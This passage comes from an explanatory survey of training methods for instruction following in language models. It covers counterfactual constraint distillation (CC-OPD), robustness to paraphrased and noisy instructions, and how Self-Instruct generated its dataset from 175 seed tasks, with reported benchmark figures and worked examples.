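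Reversal also sometimes fails. Annotators who checked 500 reversed constraints rated 85.2% perfect, 4.0% slightly wrong but acceptable and 8.4% unusable. The other 2.4% had no opposite, such as a statement that the audience is high school girls. In one unusable case, the model turned "replies must end with an exclamation mark" into "replies must end with a period". A reply ending in a question mark breaks both constraints, so it is not a correct response to the reversed instruction.

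Huang and colleagues make three criticisms of IOPO: it requires two perfect responses, its responses always differ by one constraint, and its way of inventing new constraints is complicated and potentially unstable. The need for perfect responses is a real drawback, especially when the model being trained has to write them. The claim about a fixed difference is weaker, because IOPO's prompts allow Qwen2-72B to change several constraints at once. The researchers compared their method with supervised training, DPO and KTO, another preference-learning method, but not with IOPO, so they provide no evidence here that their method works better than IOPO.

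### Scoring one response under several instructions

Two nearly identical instructions can be useful even with only one response. In *Counterfactual Constraint-Conditioned On-Policy Distillation for Multi-Constraint Instruction Following*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a teacher model score the same response with and without each constraint in the instruction, and turn the difference into a reward.

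The CC-OPD method extends on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes a response and the teacher model calculates its own probability for each token. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so it is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. When the instruction has many constraints, however, the reward doesn't distinguish between tokens the teacher favored because of a constraint and tokens it favored for some other reason.

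CC-OPD removes one constraint at a time from the instruction that the teacher sees. Let $C$ be the full set of constraints, $C_{-i}$ the same set without constraint $c_i$, and $P_T$ the probability under the teacher. All the probabilities below also depend on the request and the earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. The effect of constraint $c_i$ on token $y_t$ is

$$\delta_i(t) = \log \frac{P_T(y_t \mid C)}{P_T(y_t \mid C_{-i})}$$

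A positive value means that the constraint makes the token more likely. A negative value often means that the token violates the constraint, though removing a constraint can also shift the teacher's expectations for unrelated reasons. The total reward is

$$r_t = \log \frac{P_T(y_t \mid C)}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid C)} + \lambda\,\text{clip}\Big(\sum_i \delta_i(t),\, -c,\, c\Big)$$

with $\lambda = 2$ and $c = 5$. Clipping limits the sum to between −5 and 5, so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate. Reinforcement learning then makes tokens with high rewards more likely. The student always sees the full instruction.

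Suppose the student answers the request for 20 polite words with a message that begins "Hey Lee, please". With invented probabilities, the rewards for the three words would be:

| | "Hey" | "Lee" | "please" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Teacher, full instruction | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Teacher, without "polite" | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teacher, without "20 words" | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
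| Ordinary reward | −1.61 | 0 | +0.69 |
| Sum of constraint effects | −2.30 | 0 | +1.16 |
| Total reward | −6.21 | 0 | +3.02 |

The politeness constraint makes "Hey" ten times less likely, so the added term strengthens the penalty for it. "Please" gains reward because it is polite, but loses a little because the length limit discourages an extra word. The constraints don't affect "Lee", so its reward is the same as in ordinary distillation.

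Actual effects can be much larger. A constraint that required the phrase "Hardware Components" had an effect of +11.25 on "Hardware" and +8.57 on "Components". In another response, which lacked a required table, the table constraint had an effect of −21.3 on "These", the first word of the closing paragraph. These examples are not typical, because the researchers chose them from cases where their method differed sharply from a simpler one.

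### Comparing instructions or just adding them

The most informative result is a control that used the same edited instructions without comparing them. For each training instruction, the researchers added one copy per constraint, with that constraint removed, which made the training set about eight times as large. They then trained the student on this set with ordinary on-policy distillation. The table shows average scores on seven instruction-following benchmarks.

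| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 59.4 |
| Supervised, on the teacher's responses | 44.9 | 61.3 |
| On-policy distillation | 47.6 | 61.9 |
| On-policy distillation with constraint-removed instructions added | 47.8 | 62.3 |
| CC-OPD | 51.4 | 64.3 |
| The teacher itself | 57.8 | 62.8 |

Adding the edited instructions to the training data raised the smaller model's score by only 0.2 points, while using the difference between the original and edited instructions raised it by 3.8. Training on random subsets of the constraints, or on one constraint at a time, also helped little.

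A likely reason is that a correct response stays correct when a constraint is removed, so a student trained on both versions as separate examples can often give both the same response. CC-OPD takes the difference between the teacher's two scores for the same token, which leaves only the effect of the constraint. The control doesn't show that adding instructions would be equally useless if the edits made the old responses wrong.

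Some of CC-OPD's gain may come from exaggerating the teacher's preferences, whatever their source. ExOPD, which also pushes the student beyond the teacher but doesn't remove constraints, reached 48.9 on the smaller model at its best setting. Separating the constraints also matters less than the method's design suggests. When Zheng and colleagues compared the full instruction with one that had no constraints, the smaller model scored 50.5. This simpler version achieves about three-quarters of CC-OPD's gain over ordinary distillation, and the teacher scores each response only twice instead of about eight times.

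The researchers chose $\lambda$ and $c$ using three of the seven benchmarks. On the other four, CC-OPD beat the control by 3.3 points for the smaller model but only 0.8 for Qwen3, the stronger student, so the advantage is less certain for Qwen3.

Both students nevertheless beat their teachers on MulDimIF, one of the three benchmarks used for tuning. The 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 72.9% and its 7-billion-parameter teacher 70.1%, although the teacher scored much higher on average. The Qwen3 student was the same size as its teacher and did better on five of the seven benchmarks. Imitation alone would be unlikely to produce these results, but CC-OPD also rewards tokens for responding to the constraints more strongly than the teacher does.

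Scoring each response several times increases the computation per training step, to about 4.6 times as much for the smaller model. But CC-OPD matched ordinary distillation's best MulDimIF score in about a fifteenth as many steps, using roughly 30% of the total computation. CC-OPD also needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it can't use teachers that provide only finished text.

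## Does training on reworded or noisy instructions have the same effect?

No, because counterfactual perturbations train a model to change its response when the instruction's meaning changes. Training on reworded instructions aims to keep the response the same when only the wording changes. Researchers also train models on instructions with missing, misspelled or misplaced words so that they can handle careless typing. Neither method directly teaches a model to notice a change in meaning, such as "casual" replacing "polite", and careless edits could teach it to overlook such changes.

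### Passing one test and failing the other

A paraphrase has the same acceptable responses as the original instruction, so a reliable model should treat the two alike. Suppose one model answers every leave request in 20 polite words. Another writes a polite message only when the instruction contains the exact word "polite", and a casual one otherwise.

| Instruction | Always polite | Looks for the word "polite" |
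|---|---|---|
| Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 polite words | Right | Right |
| Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 courteous words | Right | Wrong |
| Ask my supervisor for leave in 20 casual words | Wrong | Right |

The first model is robust to rewording only because it ignores the tone requirement, so a test made only of paraphrases would favor it. The second gets both halves of the minimal pair right but fails when a word is replaced with a synonym, so it would do better on a test made only of minimal pairs.

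### How sensitive early models were

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions*, tuned T5 on 1,462 tasks with written definitions, then tested it on 119 new English tasks with intact and damaged definitions. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 40.1% at deciding whether one text follows from another when given the original definitions, 31.6% when common words such as "the" were removed, and 8.6% when the words were shuffled. When the prompt also had two worked examples, shuffling lowered the score only from 46.6% to 41.5%.

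The examples made the model more robust partly because it needed the definition less when it had them. In three of the six categories scored by exact match, T5 did better with correct examples and another task's definition than with the correct definition alone. Proper paraphrases did little harm when examples were present. With new definitions written by graduate students, the 11-billion-parameter model's score changed by two points or less in 11 of 12 categories.

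*Evaluating the Zero-Shot Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Sun, Shaib and Wallace, 2024) compared 319 new instructions, collected from graduate students, with instructions from the models' training data. The prompts contained no examples. All five models were less accurate on average with the new instructions, by 2.2 points (Flan-T5 11B) to 5.6 points (Alpaca 7B). The gap did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

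They also gave Flan-T5 11B instructions that were wrong for the task:

| Instruction | Average accuracy on seven datasets |
|---|---|
| From training, for a similar task | 60.5% |
| From training, for a different task with the same answer format | 57.4% |
| New and correct | 56.8% |
| Nonsense | 39.3% |
| From training, for a similar task, with a negation added | 30.0% |

The model did about as well with a familiar instruction for the wrong task as with a new, correct one. The scoring method probably contributed to this, because it took whichever listed answer the model gave the highest probability. But adding a single negating word halved accuracy, so the instructions still affected its answers.

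To reduce sensitivity to rewording, Sun and colleagues trained a prefix of 10 artificial tokens and left the model unchanged. They added a penalty to the ordinary prediction loss for giving different predictions under paraphrased instructions. On new instructions for a set of varied tasks, Alpaca 7B's score rose from 42.9% to 46.6%. Fine-tuning the whole model on the same paraphrases lowered its score to 42.1%.

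Some recent models handle paraphrases well. *RAIN-Merging* (2026) combines a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned one, and the merged model did slightly better on 600 paraphrased IFEval instructions than on the originals. Other models still respond inconsistently to paraphrases. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that rate robots' behavior. When the models reasoned before rating, GPT-5.1's ratings became more consistent across paraphrases, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's became less consistent.

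### Contrastive Instruction Tuning

*Contrastive Instruction Tuning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoIN, which trains a model to represent paraphrased instructions similarly. For each training example, CoIN uses a positive example that rewords the instruction but keeps the input and output, and negative examples that keep the instruction but change the input and output. It therefore never shows the model the same input with an instruction that calls for a different response.

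Let $h_i$ be the model's internal state at the last token of example $i$, $h_i^+$ the state for its positive example, and $h_{ij}^-$ the state for negative example $j$. The contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(h_i, h_i^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\text{sim}(h_i, h_{ij}^-)/\tau}}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is 0.05. With a single negative example, the loss is 0.69 if both similarities are 0.7, and 0.02 if the positive one rises to 0.9.

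A model can do well on this loss by ignoring the instruction. If $h_i$ depended only on the input and output, its similarity to the positive example would reach its maximum of 1, and the negative examples would still differ from it. CoIN also includes the ordinary supervised loss, which rewards using the instruction only when the input doesn't already reveal the task.

The researchers trained two versions of Alpaca on the same 25 datasets, one with CoIN and one with only the supervised loss. They tested both on ten language datasets from PromptBench, a benchmark of altered instructions. None of the test instructions had appeared in training.

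| Test instructions | Supervised loss only | CoIN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 69.2% | 71.1% | 1.9 |
| Misspelled words | 65.6% | 69.4% | 3.8 |
| Replaced words | 63.1% | 67.5% | 4.4 |
| Random characters added at the end | 65.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 |
| Paraphrased | 67.9% | 69.4% | 1.5 |

Yan and colleagues report an average gain of 2.5 points, though the gains in the table average 2.9. CoIN helped most with damaged text. Its gain on paraphrases was smaller than its gain on unaltered instructions, even though all its positive examples were paraphrases. The correct answer stayed the same in every test, so the results don't show whether CoIN made the model better or worse at noticing a change in meaning.

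### Training on damaged instructions

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, damaged the instructions in a set of 122,806 examples but kept the inputs and responses. They used six kinds of damage in equal proportions. The table shows each kind applied to the leave request, whose original response is the polite message asking for Friday off for a family matter.

| Damage | Possible result | Is the old response still correct? |
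|---|---|---|
| Delete common words | Ask supervisor leave 20 polite words | Yes |
| Shuffle 25% of words | Ask supervisor my for leave in 20 polite words | Yes |
| Delete 25% of words | Ask my supervisor for leave in words | Yes, but the length and tone are no longer specified |
| Replace 25% of words | Ask the supervisor for leave in 30 polite words | No |
| Insert 25% more words | Ask my supervisor for sick leave in only 20 polite words | No |
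| Misspell 25% of words | Ask my supervsor for leave in 20 poilte words | Yes |

The researchers made five versions of the data, with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the instructions damaged, and trained four models on each. The next table compares the 0% and 100% versions on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, with the models writing out their reasoning.

| Model | Original test instructions: trained on clean data | Original: trained on noisy data | Damaged test instructions: trained on clean data | Damaged: trained on noisy data |
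|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.8 | 66.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.0 | 66.2 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 83.6 | 70.8 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81.8 | 81.7 | 70.1 | 70.8 |

Noisy training clearly helped Qwen 7B with damaged instructions and Llama 8B with the original ones, and made little difference otherwise. Most of Qwen 7B's gain recovered performance it had before any instruction tuning, when it scored 54.9 on damaged instructions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, noisy training raised scores on damaged instructions by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The researchers conclude that larger models benefited more, but Qwen 72B hardly changed on either benchmark.

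Noisy training also lowered some scores. When half the training instructions were damaged, Llama 70B's score on ordinary school math problems fell from 82.3 to 80.2. The same amount of training noise lowered Qwen 7B's score on BIG-Bench Hard questions with damaged instructions from 43.2 to 41.9 when it had to answer without written reasoning. The math scores on damaged instructions are hard to trust because they rose roughly in proportion to the share of damaged test instructions, which suggests a scoring error. Qwen 7B trained on clean data scored 12.6 with a quarter of the test instructions damaged and 44.6 with all of them damaged.

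In a separate test, Llama 8B scored 62.3 on BIG-Bench Hard after training on instructions with all their words shuffled and 60.9 after training on intact instructions. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that heavy noise may push a model toward the core meaning of a task. A simpler explanation is that the inputs and responses provided most of what the model needed, as in Kung and Peng's experiments with simplified definitions.

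Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning (ANIT) also damages instructions while keeping the target output. In *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of noise: truncating, shuffling, inserting words, replacing words, adding irrelevant text, and making the instruction confusing. They then counted changed words or compared vector representations to measure how much each damaged instruction differed from the original.

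ANIT also adds small numerical changes to the model's representation of the text. It starts with random values, which are smaller when the text is already badly damaged, and adjusts them once in the direction that increases the loss. The model trains on both the damaged text and this harder version.

Training on noisy instructions raised Llama 3 8B's F1 scores by 0.4 to 1.8 points on eight datasets for tasks such as finding names and classifying text, using the best kind of noise for each dataset. Replacing random words generally worked best. Performance declined when the noise affected more than about 30% of an instruction's length.

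### When the edit changes the meaning

In one ANIT example, "give the correct answer" becomes "give the forty answer". Ignoring "forty" is reasonable because the phrase is meaningless and the rest of the prompt still explains the task. But if the edit changes "20 polite words" to "30 polite words", keeping the old response trains the model to disregard a clear requirement. If the edit deletes "polite", the old response is still correct, but the model learns to be polite without being asked, which strengthens a habit it has to override when asked for a casual message.

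The effect of noise depends on how many words are replaced. In the noisiest data from Alajrami and colleagues, one-sixth of the instructions had a quarter of their words replaced, so any given word had about a 4% chance of being replaced. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of polite and casual requests, and 4% of each have the tone word swapped while the response stays the same. A model that fits this data perfectly would give a polite response to 4% of casual requests. This effect is small, and real replacements would rarely be exact opposites. If half of the tone words were swapped, the tone word would no longer predict the tone of the response.

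Tests on damaged instructions can also reward a model for ignoring what it reads. One test question originally asked which sentence had the correct adjective order. After "correct" became "following", Llama 70B chose the other option and the researchers marked it wrong, although the question no longer had a clear answer. A higher score on such tests may mean a model is better at guessing the original instruction.

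None of the papers on CoIN, noisy instructions and ANIT reports a test in which an edited instruction required a different response, so it is unknown whether these methods make language models less responsive to changes in meaning. The closest evidence comes from text classifiers and robots.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) measured both kinds of error in models that judge whether one text follows from another. Training on random synonym replacements reduced how often synonym attacks changed BERT's answer, from 37% to 11%. But it also made BERT more likely to keep its answer when an attack swapped in an antonym. The success rate of these antonym attacks rose from 57% to 63% for BERT and from 56% to 67% for RoBERTa. Some of the "synonyms" probably changed the meaning, since the researchers chose them by similarity between word vectors.

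Some training methods avoid this tradeoff. A different method of training against synonym attacks reduced BERT's synonym errors to 22% without increasing its antonym errors. Training on both synonym and antonym edits, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart, reduced synonym errors to 26% and antonym errors to 34%. *CLINE* (2021) also trains on both edits that preserve meaning and edits that change it, and reports improvements in both robustness and sensitivity.

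Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, directly tested whether training on paraphrases made a model ignore its instructions. They studied OpenVLA, a language model that controls a robot arm in simulation. Rewording the instruction lowered its success rate from 86% to 48%. Training on paraphrases eliminated this drop, while a model trained equally long on the original wording still lost 32 points.

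The researchers measured how much OpenVLA relied on the instruction by giving it an instruction for a different task in the same scene. Training on paraphrases did not change this reliance, so the model's robustness did not come from ignoring the instruction. This held even though paraphrases are hard to check automatically. A judge model had approved all 240 paraphrases used for testing, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of them changed the task. However, an instruction for a different task is a bigger change than replacing "polite" with "casual", so the model could still miss smaller edits.

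## How does Self-Instruct generate a dataset from 175 seed tasks?

Self-Instruct has a model write new instructions, whereas paraphrasing, noise and counterfactual edits alter existing ones. Even a model that can't yet follow instructions can write new ones. Starting from 175 human-written seed tasks, Wang and colleagues showed GPT-3 short lists of tasks and let it continue them. This produced 52,445 instructions with inputs and responses for about $600. Nearly half of the examples they checked had a flaw, but GPT-3 followed instructions far better after training on the data.

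### Continuing a list of tasks

Wang and colleagues wrote the seed tasks with other members of their lab, without consulting existing datasets. Each task has an instruction and one instance, which consists of a response and, if needed, an input. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few fixed labels, and the other 150 are open-ended. All 175 form the starting task pool.

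The prompt for new instructions opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:" and lists eight instructions from the pool, numbered Task 1 to Task 8. Six come from the seeds and two from tasks that GPT-3 generated earlier. The prompt ends with "Task 9:". GPT-3 can continue the list even without following the opening line, because the most likely continuation of a numbered list of tasks is another task. It can write up to seven new tasks before generation stops at Task 16. One instruction it generated was "Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic."

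GPT-3 next labels the new instruction as a classification task or not. A second prompt shows 31 seed instructions, each followed by "Yes" or "No", and ends with the new instruction. A quote could be almost anything, so the answer here is "No".

A third prompt shows several other tasks with their inputs and responses, then gives the instruction about quotes. GPT-3 wrote the input "Topic: The importance of being honest" and then the response "Honesty is the first chapter in the book of wisdom", which it attributed to Thomas Jefferson.

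In the last step, a program filters out instructions that closely resemble one already in the pool, are too long or too short, or contain words such as "image" or "graph", which usually signal a task that a text-only model can't do. It also removes duplicate instances, instances that give different responses to the same input, and responses that just repeat the input. Instructions that pass join the pool and can appear in later prompts.

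In the code that Wang and colleagues released, GPT-3 writes all the instructions before it classifies any of them or writes any responses. This is possible because the first prompt contains only instructions. The prompts for writing instances use a fixed set of seed tasks as examples, so a wrong response never becomes an example for later ones. A badly worded instruction can still influence later instructions, but only through the two places in the first prompt reserved for generated tasks.

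Each prompt includes six seed tasks, which gives the seeds great influence. At seven new tasks per prompt, generating 52,445 instructions would take about 7,500 prompts even if the filter rejected nothing, so each seed would appear in more than 250 prompts on average.

### Why classification starts with the label

Writing the input first caused a problem for classification tasks, because GPT-3 tended to write inputs that all had the same label. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. If nine out of ten inputs are grammatical, a model can get 90% of the examples right by always answering "correct", so the data does little to teach it to look for errors.

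For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues reversed the order and had GPT-3 write a possible label first, then an input to match it. GPT-3 repeated this for the other labels. One generated instruction was to decide whether a text was for or against abortion. GPT-3 wrote the label "Pro-abortion", then a statement that women should have the right to choose.

The method resembles the counterfactual editing of Kaushik and colleagues, except that GPT-3 wrote each input from scratch instead of editing an existing text. Inputs with different labels may therefore also differ in topic, length and style. Writing the label first doesn't guarantee balanced labels. Wang and colleagues list the difficulty of producing them among the method's problems and attribute it to GPT-3's existing biases.

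Open-ended tasks keep the original order, since no one could list every possible letter or story in advance.

### A filter that removes minimal pairs

The test for resemblance uses ROUGE-L. Let $\text{LCS}(a,b)$ be the number of words in the longest sequence that appears in the same order in instructions $a$ and $b$, not necessarily side by side. If $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the instructions' lengths in words, the usual form of the score is

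$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

A new instruction joins the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

Suppose the pool contains "Write a polite message asking my supervisor for leave", which has nine words. Changing "polite" to "casual" leaves eight words in the same order, so the score is 16/18, or about 0.89, and the filter discards the new instruction. The table compares this edit with three other candidates.

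| New instruction | Score | Result | Same correct responses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a casual message asking my supervisor for leave | 0.89 | Discarded | No |
| Write a polite message asking my supervisor for leave on Friday | 0.90 | Discarded | No |
| Ask my supervisor for leave in a polite message | 0.44 | Kept | Yes |
| Give me a quote from a famous person on this topic | 0.10 | Kept | No |

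For counterfactual training, the filter gets the first three results wrong. It discards two edits that change which responses are correct and keeps a paraphrase that adds no new task. ROUGE-L measures shared wording, and a minimal pair shares nearly all of its wording by definition.

This applies to any instruction of four words or more, because replacing one of its $n$ words gives a score of at least $(n-1)/n$, which is above 0.7. The generated instructions average about 16 words, and at that length an edit that only replaces words has to replace at least five to pass.

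Wang and colleagues wanted as many different tasks as possible, and without the filter, a model continuing similar lists thousands of times would probably fill the pool with near copies. But the resulting data rarely requires a model to notice one particular word in an instruction, because the topic alone is usually enough to identify the right response.

The ROUGE-L test applies only to instructions, so two contrasting examples can both pass if they share an instruction and differ in their inputs. For example, the instruction "Write a message asking my supervisor for leave in the given tone" could have one instance with the input "Tone: polite" and another with "Tone: casual". Such pairs can't be very common, because the dataset has only about 1.6 instances per instruction.

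### What GPT-3 produced

The final dataset has 52,445 instructions, of which 11,584 are classification tasks, and 82,439 instances. Responses average 19 words, and the dataset totals about 3 million words.

To measure variety, Wang and colleagues looked for the main verb and its object in each instruction, such as "write" and "essay". They found this structure in about half of the instructions. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the dataset. Most generated instructions also shared little wording with the closest seed, though the filter guaranteed some of that difference.

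One of the researchers then checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance for each.

| Question | Yes |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Is the input appropriate? | 79% |
| Is the response correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three valid? | 54% |

GPT-3 was much better at inventing tasks than at doing them. It answered "What is your salary?" with Python code. It also wrote an instruction to generate a story from a list of words, but didn't include the list. The filter can't catch most errors like these because it doesn't check whether a response is correct.

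With a sample of 200, the true share of fully valid examples could be anywhere between about 47% and 61% from sampling error alone. The checking also seems to have been lenient, since one response marked as correct explains how to tie shoelaces by wrapping the lace around the shoe several times and tucking in the end.

### How well the trained model did

Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on this data for two passes, at a cost of $338. They varied the layout of the prompts, for example by including or leaving out the label "Input:", so that the model wouldn't depend on one format. They also trained GPT-3 on about 50,000 examples from each of two human-written collections, T0's training data and Super-NaturalInstructions (which Kung and Peng used under the name NatInst-V2).

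The table shows scores on the 119 Super-NaturalInstructions test tasks and human ratings of responses to the 252 new instructions, which cover practical uses such as email and programming. A is the top grade, and B means acceptable with minor flaws. InstructGPT is OpenAI's instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. The researchers left its later versions out of the Super-NaturalInstructions comparison because they had probably been trained on the test tasks.

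| Model | ROUGE-L on the benchmark | Rated A, out of 252 | Rated A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-3, T0 data | 37.9 | 44 | 75 |
| GPT-3, Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 | 74 | 104 |
| GPT-3, Self-Instruct and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 | 83 | 137 |
| GPT-3, Self-Instruct | 39.9 | 112 | 161 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 | 128 | 173 |
| InstructGPT-002 | Not tested | 168 | 208 |
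| InstructGPT-003 | Not tested | 192 | 222 |

All of these models are out of date, so their scores are useful only for comparing the datasets. GPT-3 trained on its own output came close to InstructGPT-001, which OpenAI had trained on human-written data and private user requests. It gave 12 fewer acceptable responses on the 252 instructions, a gap of about 5 percentage points.

Some of the rise from 6.8 to 39.9 on the benchmark probably came from the model learning when to stop. The researchers set no stopping signal in these tests, and extra text lowers ROUGE-L even when it follows a good answer.

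Which data is best also depends on the test. Adding Super-NaturalInstructions to the Self-Instruct data raised the benchmark score by 11.7 points but lowered the number of acceptable responses from 161 to 137. Wang and colleagues attribute the high benchmark scores of models trained on that collection to its similarity to the benchmark in style and formatting. For the practical requests, the flawed generated data was better than either human-written collection.

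The human ratings also have weaknesses. The raters were members of the research team, although they didn't know which model had produced each response. Two people rated every response independently, but the published figures come from only one of them. They agreed fairly well on whether a response was acceptable (Cohen's kappa of 0.75), and the second rater's results showed the same trends.

### How much the generated data added

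Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on smaller amounts of data and had people rate the resulting models' responses to the same 252 instructions. The model trained on only the 175 seed tasks earned an A on 31.0% of the instructions, compared with 44.4% for the model trained on the full dataset. Untuned GPT-3 earned no A's, so the seed tasks alone produced about 70% of the improvement.

Training on the seeds alone even did slightly better than training on 50,000 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions, which earned an A on 29.4%. This may be partly because the same research group wrote both the seeds and the test. The seed instructions shared more wording with the 252 practical instructions (average ROUGE-L of 0.34 for the closest match) than with the benchmark's (0.21).

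Ratings almost stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions, and benchmark gains leveled off after only a few hundred. Training GPT-3 on responses that InstructGPT-003 had rewritten still raised its share of A's from 44.4% to 54.4%. That was higher than InstructGPT-001's 50.8% but far below InstructGPT-003's own 76.2%. The quality of the responses therefore limited GPT-3 more than the number of instructions did.

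### Why flawed data still helped

GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks when its prompt included examples, which is how it wrote the training data, but it did not reliably answer when given only an instruction. Even a wrong response can help teach it to do so if the response has the right form. For example, an incorrect zip code still shows that a request for a zip code should be answered with five digits and nothing more. Wang and colleagues say that most of the flawed examples were in the correct format or partly correct. An early version of their paper suggested that human feedback might be replaceable because large models are already familiar with instructions from pretraining.

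This is close to what researchers now call the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly brings it out. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, gave the idea a measurable form. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

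$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is program $P$ with access to the model. The program's length includes any training data, added weights or prompt it contains. No one can compute the true minimum, so the researchers set an upper limit by finding short programs that worked. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion parameters on math, translation and instruction following. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks.

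Critics of the hypothesis point out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training. Measurements by Vergara-Browne and colleagues partly support them. Programs typically needed megabytes to gigabytes to get the best performance out of a model that had only been pretrained. The Self-Instruct results are similar, with a large gain from 175 examples and a smaller one from tens of thousands more.

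The fact that a small amount of information is enough doesn't explain why wrong information did so little harm. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) offers more direct evidence. Models trained on responses alone learned to follow instructions, which suggests that a model doesn't have to learn which response goes with which instruction. Models trained on a single narrow task, such as writing poems or solving math problems, also learned to follow other kinds of instruction. If the pairing matters that little, a response that doesn't fit its instruction can still be useful as an example of what a response looks like.

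The pairing matters to some extent, since rewriting the responses would probably have helped less otherwise. It should matter most when a small difference in the instruction changes the correct response. Self-Instruct data contains few such cases, and the tests of GPT-3 were not designed to measure them.

Errors in the data also lower scores more on tests of knowledge or skill. *How Far Can Camels Go?* reports that LLaMA 13B got worse on all five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, languages and coding after training on the Self-Instruct data.

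| Benchmark | LLaMA 13B, untuned | Self-Instruct data | Super-NaturalInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 42.3 | 30.4 | 49.7 |
| GSM (school math) | 14.5 | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 30.7 | 4.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in several languages) | 43.2 | 41.3 | 50.2 |
| Codex-Eval (coding) | 28.6 | 12.5 | 12.9 |

Short responses may explain some of these losses. Both datasets have them, and both lowered scores in math, reasoning and coding, where a model benefits from writing at length. But Super-NaturalInstructions raised the MMLU score while the Self-Instruct data cut it by 12 points, so errors in the generated data are a more likely cause of that loss. LLaMA was trained on errors GPT-3 had made. Wang and colleagues didn't run these benchmarks on GPT-3, so we don't know whether training on its own errors made GPT-3 less knowledgeable too.

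Code is hard for Self-Instruct because a program that is almost right may not run. *SelfCodeAlign*, a later method for generating coding data, cites earlier work in which training on code data from Self-Instruct gave worse results than training on naturally occurring instructions and responses. It attributes good results to controlling variety and checking responses, and says the original method doesn't do both.

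### Limits that Wang and colleagues named

Wang and colleagues expected most of the benefit to go to tasks that are common in the pretraining text, leaving the model unreliable on unusual instructions. Some of the trained model's failures fit that expectation. It returned "David wears a hat everyday" almost unchanged when asked to make the sentence alliterative by using synonyms. When asked for a Jira ticket (an entry in a task-tracking system) about bringing in a new employee, it wrote a message asking someone to explain how that process works. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the model fails on unusual requests.

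The researchers also thought the method might work best with large models, since it relies on what the model already knows. They generated data only with the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so their experiments can't confirm this. If so, groups without much computing power would benefit least, although training on human-written instructions also helps larger models more than smaller ones.

They were also concerned about social bias. GPT-3 may write stereotypes or slurs into its tasks and responses, and training it on them could make it produce more. The filter does little to prevent this because it checks wording, length and repetition, but not how a response portrays people.

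## How have later frameworks changed the Self-Instruct procedure?

Later frameworks mostly still have a model write its own training tasks, but they change the steps around it. Some get instructions differently, for example by rewriting old ones or having a chat model imitate a user. Others take responses from a stronger model or from human-written web pages. Some also check whether a response is correct, which Self-Instruct did not do. By 2025, researchers were having models reason before writing a task and were keeping only the tasks that passed a test. Much of the resulting data is distilled, even when its makers describe the method as self-alignment.

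### Fewer seeds and more phrasings

*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2023) uses a method similar to Self-Instruct, developed at about the same time, but needs only 15 human-written examples. Each prompt contains three of them, and the model generates a fourth, consisting of an instruction, an input and any limits on the answer, such as a list of permitted labels. The model generates this part with some randomness, for variety, and then generates the response by always choosing the most likely next token, for accuracy.

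An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, text-davinci-002, generated 68,478 examples. It also rephrased the instructions, usually in two new ways each, while keeping the inputs and responses, which brought the total to 240,670. In a check of 200 of the original examples, 56.5% were fully correct, close to the 54% for Self-Instruct.

They trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 on this data and on human-written data from Super-NaturalInstructions. The scores are too old to be informative about current models, but they can be used to compare the datasets. LMentry is a test of elementary language tasks.

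| Training data | Super-NaturalInstructions | BIG-Bench Hard | LMentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64,000 human-written examples | 54.0 | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| 64,000 generated examples | 51.9 | 16.0 | 42.0 |
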